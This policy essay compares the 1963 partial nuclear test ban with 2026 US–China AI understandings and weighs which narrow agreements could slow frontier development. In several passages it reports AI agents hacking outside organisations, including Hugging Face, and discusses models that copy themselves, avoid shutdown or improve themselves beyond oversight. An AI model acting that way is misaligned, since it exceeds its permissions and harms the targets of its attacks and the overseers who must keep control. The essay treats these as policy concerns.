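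These figures show that the treaty did not stop the build-up, but not that it caused any of it. Most of the American growth came before 1963, and *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) attributes it to rivalry between the armed services, a belief that better technology would bring security, and a very demanding standard for deterring Moscow. None of these depended on where the weapons were tested. The Soviet Union was far behind and had strong reasons to catch up.

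The treaty succeeded most clearly in reducing fallout. By the mid-1960s nuclear tests had nearly doubled the amount of radiocarbon in the air of the northern hemisphere, and the level then fell for decades. Hardly any of this decline came from radioactive decay, because radiocarbon has a half-life of about 5,700 years. The oceans and plants absorbed the excess, and the superpowers had stopped adding to it. Much less strontium-90 fell to the ground, too. France and China carried out about 70 atmospheric tests after the treaty, fewer than the superpowers had in 1962 alone.

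The testing pause that began in 1958 had lasted less than three years, but after the 1963 treaty the superpowers never tested in the air again. In 1975 Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the treaty perhaps an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster."

### Paying for agreement

Scoville wrote that Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to win wide support for the test ban, and that the Soviet government probably faced similar pressures. He thought that safeguards like those the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963 might do more harm than an agreement's limits did good.

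The test figures support him only in part. The United States went from 10 underground tests in 1961 to 57 in 1962, before anyone had negotiated the safeguards. The number stayed near that level afterwards, so the safeguards seem to have protected an already large programme. That protection still kept the weapons laboratories busy with work that a full ban would have ended, and gave them a lasting reason to oppose one.

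Scoville's later examples are stronger. The superpowers signed a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in July 1974 but postponed its start until the end of March 1976. The United States carried out 15 tests above that size in those 20 months, compared with three in the previous three years, and officials used the treaty to ask Congress for extra testing money. Scoville also says that President Nixon reportedly agreed to speed up the Trident missile submarine so that the Joint Chiefs would support the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

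In each case, the concessions went to the agreement's opponents, leaving them with more money and more projects to defend. This could hurt the chances of a wider agreement more than satisfying people who wanted one, which is how a narrow deal is usually thought to act as a substitute.

### How public concern faded

*From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), shows how strong the public movement against testing had been. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) drew thousands of people to Madison Square Garden in May 1960. In late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the pause in testing to continue.

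After the Senate approved the treaty in September 1963, almost every measure of public concern about nuclear weapons that Boyer examined fell. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 per cent, and the subject soon dropped off the list of problems people named. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. In 1969 SANE removed the word "Nuclear" from its name.

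Boyer thinks the treaties of the period made people feel safer than they were. He also argues that the danger became harder to imagine once explosions went underground, because television had no more mushroom clouds to show and there were fewer novels and films about them. This would explain how a narrow agreement could take the pressure off while the race went on. But he gives several other causes for the decline in public concern. Publicity for nuclear power made the atom seem benign. Strategy became a subject for specialists, and deterrence theory implied that large arsenals kept the peace. The Vietnam War took over the news and campaigners' energy. Student radicals modelled themselves on the civil rights movement and went to organise in poor neighbourhoods, where they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than the arms race.

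Vietnam cannot explain all of the decline, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major escalation of February 1965. Relief after the Cuban crisis is a better explanation, but it was not enough by itself. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that peace movements had been flourishing a year earlier, after the crisis had ended. He attributed the change of mood to a combination of the calmer situation in Cuba, the test ban and signs of better relations with Moscow. The decline was slower in some other countries. Antinuclear marches at Easter 1964 drew about half a million people in twenty countries, more than twice as many as in 1962.

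One manifesto links the treaty to a decision to campaign on other issues. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the student left, published it soon after the treaty was announced. The manifesto cited the treaty as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war, and concluded that radicals could trust the government to manage that danger while they fought its other policies. The group had other reasons to stop campaigning on nuclear weapons, since it found the older peace groups timid and undemocratic, but the treaty made doing so seem safe.

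The treaty probably reduced public pressure, though nobody can say by how much. It is less clear that the lost pressure would have led to a wider agreement. The superpowers agreed to limit strategic arms in 1972, when American concern about nuclear war was near its lowest. In a 1969 poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent named Vietnam and 2 per cent named the danger of nuclear war. Fear was greatest from 1957 to 1962, but those years did not produce a full test ban.

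### Why perfect compliance may prove little

Neither superpower went back to testing in the air after the 1963 treaty. But *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why rivals that keep a modest agreement for decades would not necessarily keep a more demanding one.

They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has forgotten that orchestras choose what they play, so one with less time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by choosing Haydn over Mahler.

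Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect somebody to break. Downs and his co-authors therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Most of the arms agreements they examine are shallow. The 1972 freeze, for example, capped American land-based missile launchers at their existing number, and the United States was not building any more.

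Deeper agreements are harder to keep because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In a model by three political scientists, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by raising tariffs again. Two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The political scientists also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an unusually ambitious limit on warships, which several signatories broke. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced.

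A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why we may learn so little from a long record of compliance. Suppose a state would lose 10 by breaking an arms agreement, through damage to its reputation and its rival's response. It would gain only 2 by cheating on a ban on atmospheric tests, because it can test underground legally, but 30 by cheating on a freeze on all new weapons. The state will keep the test ban for fifty years, yet it would break the freeze at the first opportunity. An observer who sees it keep the test ban learns only that its loss from cheating is above 2, and learns nothing new in the fiftieth year unless the gain from cheating has grown.

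The pressure on the superpowers to cheat probably grew at times. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to test missile defences in the atmosphere, and by the late 1960s both countries were building such defences. They still kept to the ban, which is stronger evidence that it could hold than compliance in a quiet year would be. But the pressure was never close to what a state would feel if it thought a rival was about to overtake it for good.

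Whether the test ban was shallow also depends on what one compares it with. The superpowers carried out 117 tests above ground or under water in 1962, and if they would have continued at anything like that rate, the ban changed their conduct a great deal. It had much less effect on how fast they developed weapons. Their compliance is therefore good evidence that rivals will make a real sacrifice to stop one kind of pollution, but poor evidence that they will stop competing.

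Downs and his co-authors show that many agreements are shallow, but not that shallow agreements block deeper ones. They accept that the treaties on missiles and conventional forces signed at the end of the Cold War went deeper without strong enforcement, but they doubt how much this proves, because the Soviet system was disappearing.

### Whether there was a fuller ban to lose

A narrow agreement that takes the place of a wider one does harm only if the wider one was possible. A full ban was not possible in July 1963, because Khrushchev refused inspections and the Joint Chiefs were opposed, so the alternative was probably no treaty.

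Scoville took a middle position. He thought negotiators should at least have frozen underground testing at existing or low levels if they could not work out how to check a full ban. Large underground explosions were fairly easy to detect, so a limit on their size might have been possible well before 1974. But a limit would have conflicted with the demand for an aggressive underground programme, and Kennedy might have lost the Chiefs' support. Scoville's proposal is the best reason to think that the superpowers could have done better in 1963, though adopting it would have required a president willing to take that risk.

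The benefit to health also counts even if no further agreement followed. Suppose the partial ban cut the chance of a full ban within ten years from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Signing it was then a mistake only if a full ban would have been worth more than 19 times as much as the partial one. Someone who thought a full ban would end the arms race might value it that highly, but someone who thought it would mainly slow the design of new warheads would not.

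Finally, public concern came back. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* agrees that the treaty helped persuade activists and the public that the danger had passed. It dates the revival to the late 1970s, after the Vietnam War, when accidents at nuclear power plants and worsening relations with Moscow renewed the fear. By 1980 American groups were uniting behind a proposal to freeze the arms race. Randall Forsberg, who wrote it, had become interested in the subject when she learned that talks on a full test ban had stalled with one side at seven inspections and the other at three, and wondered why they hadn't settled on five.

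The demand for restraint later revived, so the test ban had not ended it permanently. Boyer replies that much time had been lost. Between 1963 and 1979 the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 28,000, and both sides put several warheads on a single missile. A fifteen-year delay does much more harm when the technology is moving quickly.

### Chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit

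The US–China agreements on AI are too recent to show whether they are substitutes, but they have not slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department announced limits on AI chip sales abroad as an interim final rule, which a department can put into force before it has finished hearing objections (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

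The rule closes a gap in the earlier controls, which let a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip rent time on one in another country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule restricts exports to data centres that sell "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. It also requires licences for five more countries. American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

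No public evidence suggests that the rule was a new safeguard, a concession to hawks in return for the summit. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report based on CNN's, describes a long argument inside the administration about overseas chip sales. It also describes an investigation, begun in 2024, of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The investigation was part of an inquiry into whether foreign firms were diverting the chips to China. Those disputes would probably have led to a rule even without a summit. The timing does show that Washington did not think an understanding with Beijing on military AI required it to ease the contest over chips, and that Beijing was willing to go ahead with the meeting anyway.

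There is also little sign yet that the September agreements weakened demands to slow AI development. Calls for a slowdown continued through the autumn. But ten weeks is a short time, and Rabinowitch noticed the change of mood only some months after the 1963 treaty. A fair test would be to ask the same people the same question about AI risk before and after an agreement, and compare the change with the change in countries where the agreement got little attention.

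There is reason to expect less relief than in 1963, because the test ban removed most of the harm that had frightened people, while the AI incident channel and the AI Dialogue remove none. If AI systems keep breaking into computer networks, people will still notice, whatever the two governments have agreed. The agreements could have more effect on officials, who can answer a demand for limits by saying that talks are under way. Someone who fears a loss of control over AI might think a limit on frontier development worth far more than a communication channel. If she values it more than 100 times as much, the channel would do more harm than good by her reckoning even if it cut the chance of a limit only from 5 per cent to 4. But she would first need evidence that the channel lowers that chance, since it might raise it instead.

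The closer parallel to underground testing would be an agreement that kept dangerous models from the public while companies went on training them internally. The public would see fewer AI-assisted attacks, and the most capable systems would be out of sight, as bomb tests were after 1963. Private models can still do harm, as when internal models hacked outside organisations in July 2026. Neither government has proposed such a deal, but both would find it attractive, because it would address voters' most likely complaint and neither side would lose its place in the race.

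## Whether US–China AI understandings reach frontier development

The United States and China have not promised each other to stop or slow the training of more capable models. A narrow agreement might still restrict frontier development without naming it, by ruling out some part of the work. It would not do so if both sides could comply fully and still do everything frontier development involves. The 1963 test ban, for example, prohibited atmospheric testing but let states keep testing underground as long as the radioactive debris stayed within their borders.

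An understanding that doesn't limit frontier development today could do so later. Suppose the two countries capped each training run at eight times the computing power of the largest one so far. Neither would have to change anything at first, but if the largest runs tripled in size every year, they would reach the cap in a little under two years.

An agreement that does not limit an activity may still be useful. A hotline may prevent a war, for example, even though it limits none of its owners' weapons. But such an agreement provides no evidence that a rival would ever give up any part of the activity, so it does not change the adversary argument.

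Most of the US–China understandings do not limit frontier development. Both countries could send every warning the AI incident channel is meant to carry, leave nuclear launch decisions to people as the Lima statement says, and put a human in charge of every military decision under the broadest reading of the Shenzhen understanding, while still training the strongest models they can. The AI Dialogue is harder to judge because the governments have not settled what it should lead to, and some people hope it will come to cover frontier development.

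### What the AI Dialogue is for

The Dialogue grew out of the Beijing summit of May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Beijing described the subject more broadly. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to promote AI development and improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

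Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the first session in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the session took place within the regular trade consultations. AI therefore shared an agenda with tariffs and investment, which makes it easier for either side to bargain with safety measures.

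Bessent then told CNBC that he hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that escape control and non-state actors who attack computer networks. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he also blamed OpenAI's management for one of the July incidents, in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. On this view, governments can properly discuss loss of control, while companies decide how fast to develop AI.

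The September texts gave the Dialogue a modest purpose. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House as saying that it exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits," and the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), gives the same purpose. A government can fully meet that commitment by attending and talking, so the Dialogue does not constrain frontier development.

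The two governments also disagree about what the talks might become. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." On 28 September Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China would also keep talking to Washington (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that in October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Wang did not say the rules should limit training. He linked them to common prosperity as well as common security, so they might cover poorer countries' access to AI but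 not frontier development.

On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent gave his most specific agenda. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This is more substantial than an exchange of views, but a company could thoroughly test every product before release and still run a more dangerous model internally. The models that hacked outside organisations in July were internal ones.

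Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on an answer would go beyond Bessent's agenda by turning good practice into a duty. The duty would still apply at release, though a demanding enough one might make some models not worth training.

Officials had scheduled the Dialogue's next round for November, and Bessent had said that they would meet in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether a separate round took place or what it produced. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin still described it as due that month. Bessent had also said that the summit would advance the Dialogue, so the presidents may have covered some of the Dialogue's business themselves.

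### What Trump and Xi said

The two presidents have taken opposite positions in public. Before they met at the White House on 24 September, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is." The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, though the words could literally describe a freeze. Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

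Trump and Xi repeated the disagreement in Shenzhen. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and includes no remark by Trump on the subject. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item from a news aggregator, reports that they agreed on some guardrails and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. If the guardrails cover superintelligence, the lack of a definition would make violations hard to identify.

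In this exchange President Trump was the one refusing limits, which counts against the claim that only Beijing is blocking them. But Xi's words do not show that China would accept a limit on frontier development. A government can let its companies train whatever they like while believing that every model it allows is under human control. Xi also risked little by sounding willing while Trump was refusing, and a country that is behind gains most from rules that slow the leader. American officials could learn more by asking Xi which models he thinks are out of control, and what he would do if one of them were Chinese.

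Bessent was clearer about the limits of what the leaders had agreed, saying that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition." In effect, he was saying that it did not address the AI race. He wants American laboratories to keep their lead, so an agreement that leaves frontier development alone would be easy for him to accept.

### Security threats and technological competition

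Shortly before the September talks, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a post that many observers took as a list of Chinese conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". The Center wants the two countries to start from that distinction.

Separating security threats from competition works well for some subjects. If a criminal group used AI to attack hospitals, neither government would gain a competitive advantage by letting the attacks continue. Other cases are much harder to classify. Anthropic let partner organisations use Mythos, its model for finding software weaknesses, to repair their systems. By July the scheme covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused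 a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese official could say that unrepaired Chinese networks are a security threat and that withholding the model is competition. An American official could answer that giving China the model would itself be a security threat.

Chips raise the same problem. Washington defends its export controls on security grounds. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports, and told it not to politicise technical questions. Beijing responds similarly to American complaints about distillation.

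Frontier training doesn't fit wholly into either category, because the same run can produce a dangerous model and a commercial lead. Much therefore depends on how the two sides would define a threat. A definition based on conduct, such as a model breaking into outside computers, would apply equally to both countries, but only after something had gone wrong. A definition based on capability, such as skill at finding software flaws, would give earlier warning. But it would catch American models first, because they are ahead, and Washington might well see it as an attempt to gain a competitive advantage. Tests of behaviour are a possible compromise. Developers could check whether a model tries to copy itself or avoid shutdown. Even a weak model might do either, so these tests would be less likely to single out American models.

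The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition of "loss of control" and expanding it later. Citing Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, it notes that Chinese writers define the term in many ways. It adds that a government that wants to avoid agreement can always dispute a definition.

The broadcaster's second condition was that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies. It wanted Washington to investigate firms such as Anthropic, publish the firms' rules for identifying and restricting users, and let third parties audit them. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done most of this. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for some weeks in June, and state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. American companies face more restrictions at home than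 Chinese open models do, because Washington exempted those models from its framework for checking new releases.

That answer is only partly convincing. An Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier models, but only from January 2028. The administration has kept the framework secret, so Beijing could fairly say that it can't examine the rules. The United States could strengthen its position by publishing them, without waiting for China to act.

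### Four views of what the talks should do

Members of the Trump administration want to keep agreements away from the frontier and stay ahead. They have better arguments than Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause. In May he argued that the American lead also lets Washington put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", as Lawder reported. A country with the best models can also repair its own software before attackers with weaker models find the flaws. Agreements on incidents and non-state actors address dangers that neither side wants, without making the American lead depend on Chinese honesty.

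Bessent's suggestion that the laboratories can slow down by themselves is the weakest part of this case. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. Anthropic said the industry needed a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote in favour of coordinating to slow development as needed. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its competitors, so each laboratory faces a domestic version of the adversary argument. Anthropic's condition that the mechanism be lawful raises another obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law.

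Chris McGuire, a former Biden official cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, favours tighter export controls to keep the largest possible US lead. He also wants an agreement that would place some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". A country with a long lead can accept a small limit more easily than one with a short lead, so the two policies may support each other.

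MacCarthy and Schonander reject McGuire's second aim for now. They want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. They would leave out chip controls, China's access to American models and pressure on China to stop releasing open models. They draw on the idea of parallel action, which Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own systems safer because it wants to, and the talks help it do so better.

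This approach has an advantage over a treaty, because neither side makes a promise it could break. Sheehan also thinks that safety work done as a concession would be poor, because it takes sustained effort that a rival can't order. He says that American officials shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who claim to take a risk seriously, but in a long conversation it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and begun to build safeguards. Without such conversations, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side is racing recklessly. Sullivan's defence of the Lima statement fits this view. He says it proved that the two powers could manage one risk while competing hard. MacCarthy and Schonander treat the statement as a model. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce the principle, while each country had its own reasons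 to follow it.

The talks also need the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander say that in Geneva in 2024, American technical experts met Chinese political officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. Two trade negotiators led the September 2026 session, and it is unclear whether that was an improvement.

Parallel action can't produce restraint that is worthwhile only if both sides join in. Suppose a country that slowed down alone would gain 3 in safety but lose 10 in position, while if both countries slowed, each would gain 6 in safety and lose no position. Each country, acting in its own interest, would keep racing, because slowing alone would leave it 7 worse off. Yet both would be 6 better off if they slowed together. The adversary argument concerns cases like this. Better testing is different, because a company that tests its models well is safer whatever its rivals do. Sheehan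 accepts that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

The Center for American Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to discuss pacing now. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Its signatories are not asking the United States to stop alone, and the letter doesn't specify how pacing would work.

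According to the think tank, safety research lacks time more than it lacks chips, energy or money. It also suspects that the people who could design a workable limit won't put much effort into it until a government treats it as possible. It proposed five results for the September talks:

- a communication link for urgent AI safety concerns;
- a definition of the threats that would require both sides to slow down;
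- a regular working group on pacing, with scientists and companies as well as officials;
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public;
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The governments agreed on the communication link and on regular talks, though the sentences establishing the Dialogue do not mention pacing. The research proposal is unusual because it could work even if only one side followed it. If Chinese developers used published American methods to make their models more controllable, Americans would be safer too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom the think tank quotes, recommends similar openness about accidents. She thinks the United States could greatly influence China by honestly showing it what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. She calls the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence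 so far of what losing control could look like.

The think tank says that there is little downside in raising the subject. By the rule for accepting a ban this is nearly right, because a conversation gives a rival almost nothing to exploit. It could do political harm, since Beijing may take an American request to discuss slowing down as fear of losing. The plan is also less drastic than its name suggests. If the governments agreed on what danger would trigger a slowdown, both could keep training at full speed until the trigger was met. The agreement would not affect frontier development at first. It might later, but only if both governments admitted that the trigger had been met, and each would have a strong reason to deny it.

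A fourth group distrusts commitments from Beijing on almost any subject. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, finds it ironic that China calls on both sides to "honor our words", citing industrial espionage, theft of intellectual property, the seizure of islands and the smuggling of American chips. The American delegation to Beijing in May had instructions to throw away anything it received there, probably for fear of spying. Harding wants Washington to hold China to account for commitments it fails to keep, and expects no grand bargains.

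Harding says little about AI, but his argument extends to it easily. Some items on his list are ordinary rivalry and break no agreement. A better example for this view is the promise Xi and President Obama made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Private security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. A secret training run would be hard to trace, as the theft of secrets is.

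Yet Harding approves of several results of the Beijing summit, such as China's promises to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year. He does so partly because the United States gave up nothing important to its security. American officials can also easily check the aircraft purchases. Distrust of Beijing is therefore a reason to choose agreements that the United States can check or that would do it little harm if China broke them. A state following this advice could have signed the 1963 test ban.

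### What could play the part of atmospheric testing

Atmospheric testing could be banned without ending the arms race and was fairly easy to monitor from outside, but giving it up was still a sacrifice for both superpowers. An AI agreement with all three features would be the closest modern equivalent to the 1963 test ban.

A ban on releasing dangerous models to the public comes close, since releases are visible and companies could go on training in private. But it would hurt China far more than the United States. Almost all Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, and China relies on this to spread its technology abroad. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on the subject as a hidden attempt to hold it back.

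Four other candidates would divide the cost more evenly.

| Possible agreement | Separable from the race? | Could a rival detect a breach? | What each side gives up | Sidesteps frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Hardly, but a breach would do little harm | Some technical knowledge | Yes |
| No AI attacks on infrastructure in peacetime | Yes | The damage, but often not the culprit | A weapon, and secret preparations to use it | Yes |
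| Notice of the largest training runs | Yes | Partly, from data centres and new models | Secrecy about timing | Yes |
| No unsupervised self-improvement | Doubtful | Hardly at all | Possibly the fastest way to better models | No |

Sheehan thinks sharing tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape its operator's control could be one of the most valuable results of the talks. But such tests could also help a developer build the dangerous capability. Someone with a set of hard problems in pathogen design and a way to mark the answers could train a model to get better at them. Sheehan would therefore share only what helps safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he says, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

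His point still holds when the figures are compounded. Suppose "25 per cent safer" means that a technique removes a quarter of the remaining risk. Ten such techniques would leave about 6 per cent of the original risk and make the model about 22 per cent more capable. Real techniques would overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller, and no one can measure either quantity so precisely. But the example shows why a government could share much of its safety research without losing much of its lead. An agreement to do so would be easy to make but, like the hotline, would reveal little about a rival's willingness to stop.

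The United States and China could promise not to use AI against each other's power grids, water supplies or hospitals in peacetime. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, has suggested that the two governments define red lines for AI-assisted cyber operations. Washington floated a weaker plan before the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the plan was for laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks.

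A promise not to attack infrastructure would require real restraint, since both armed forces would want to disable it in a war and have to prepare in peacetime. Harding expects China to go on hacking American infrastructure whatever the presidents agree. Violations would also be much harder to detect than in 1963. A blackout is obvious, but the victim may need months to establish who caused it, and quiet preparations inside a network may never be discovered. A government that broke its promise could also blame criminals, who can download a capable model and use it, whereas only a handful of states could set off a nuclear explosion.

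**Notice of training runs.** Ruhl suggests that each country tell the other about its major training runs, which would establish a practice that a later limit on training would need. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major run and how to measure it. Each could partly check the other's notices with satellite images, which show large data centres being built and allow estimates of their electricity use. The images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. If a company began selling a much stronger model and its government had never given notice of a training run, the other country would have reason to suspect a breach.

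That check fails for models that a company keeps to itself. A developer could also divide its work into runs just below the threshold, or use better methods to improve a model without more computing power. Each side would have to reveal its progress earlier, and companies would object to competitors learning about it. Notice would still not limit frontier development, because nobody would have to train less. But notice would be a more useful first step than another general statement, because each government would find out how much of the other's activity it could see.

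In recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its own successors, which would then do the same. The Center for American Progress fears that this could take AI development beyond human oversight. A rule requiring people to direct each stage would apply to frontier development, because it would forbid one way of doing it.

Whether a country could give up unsupervised AI research and remain competitive depends on how much faster it would be than research directed by people. If the difference were small, a rule against it would resemble the test ban, with human-led research still allowed as underground testing was. If the difference were very large, a country that kept the rule might fall too far behind one that broke it to catch up. "Unsupervised" is also as hard to define as "human control" in the Lima statement, since a manager who spends a minute approving a summary of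 a thousand experiments is supervising them only formally.

A breach would leave almost no evidence outside the building. The rival would see faster progress, but that could also come from new chips or from better or stolen ideas. The earlier example of frontier training used invented stakes, a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,000. With those stakes and a one-in-ten chance of detection, a wary state should accept the rule only if it thought the chance of cheating was below about 11 per cent.

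The chance that China would secretly let its models improve themselves might be lower than it seems, because China would be the first to suffer if they escaped control. A secret bomb test in space, by contrast, would have given a state some knowledge at little risk to itself. Chinese leaders guard the Party's power closely and have as much reason as anyone in Washington to worry about losing control of such a system. Advisers who expect a self-improving system to escape its makers therefore have less reason to fear that China would build one secretly. Those who expect it to remain obedient and give its owner a lasting lead would want far better monitoring than either country now has.
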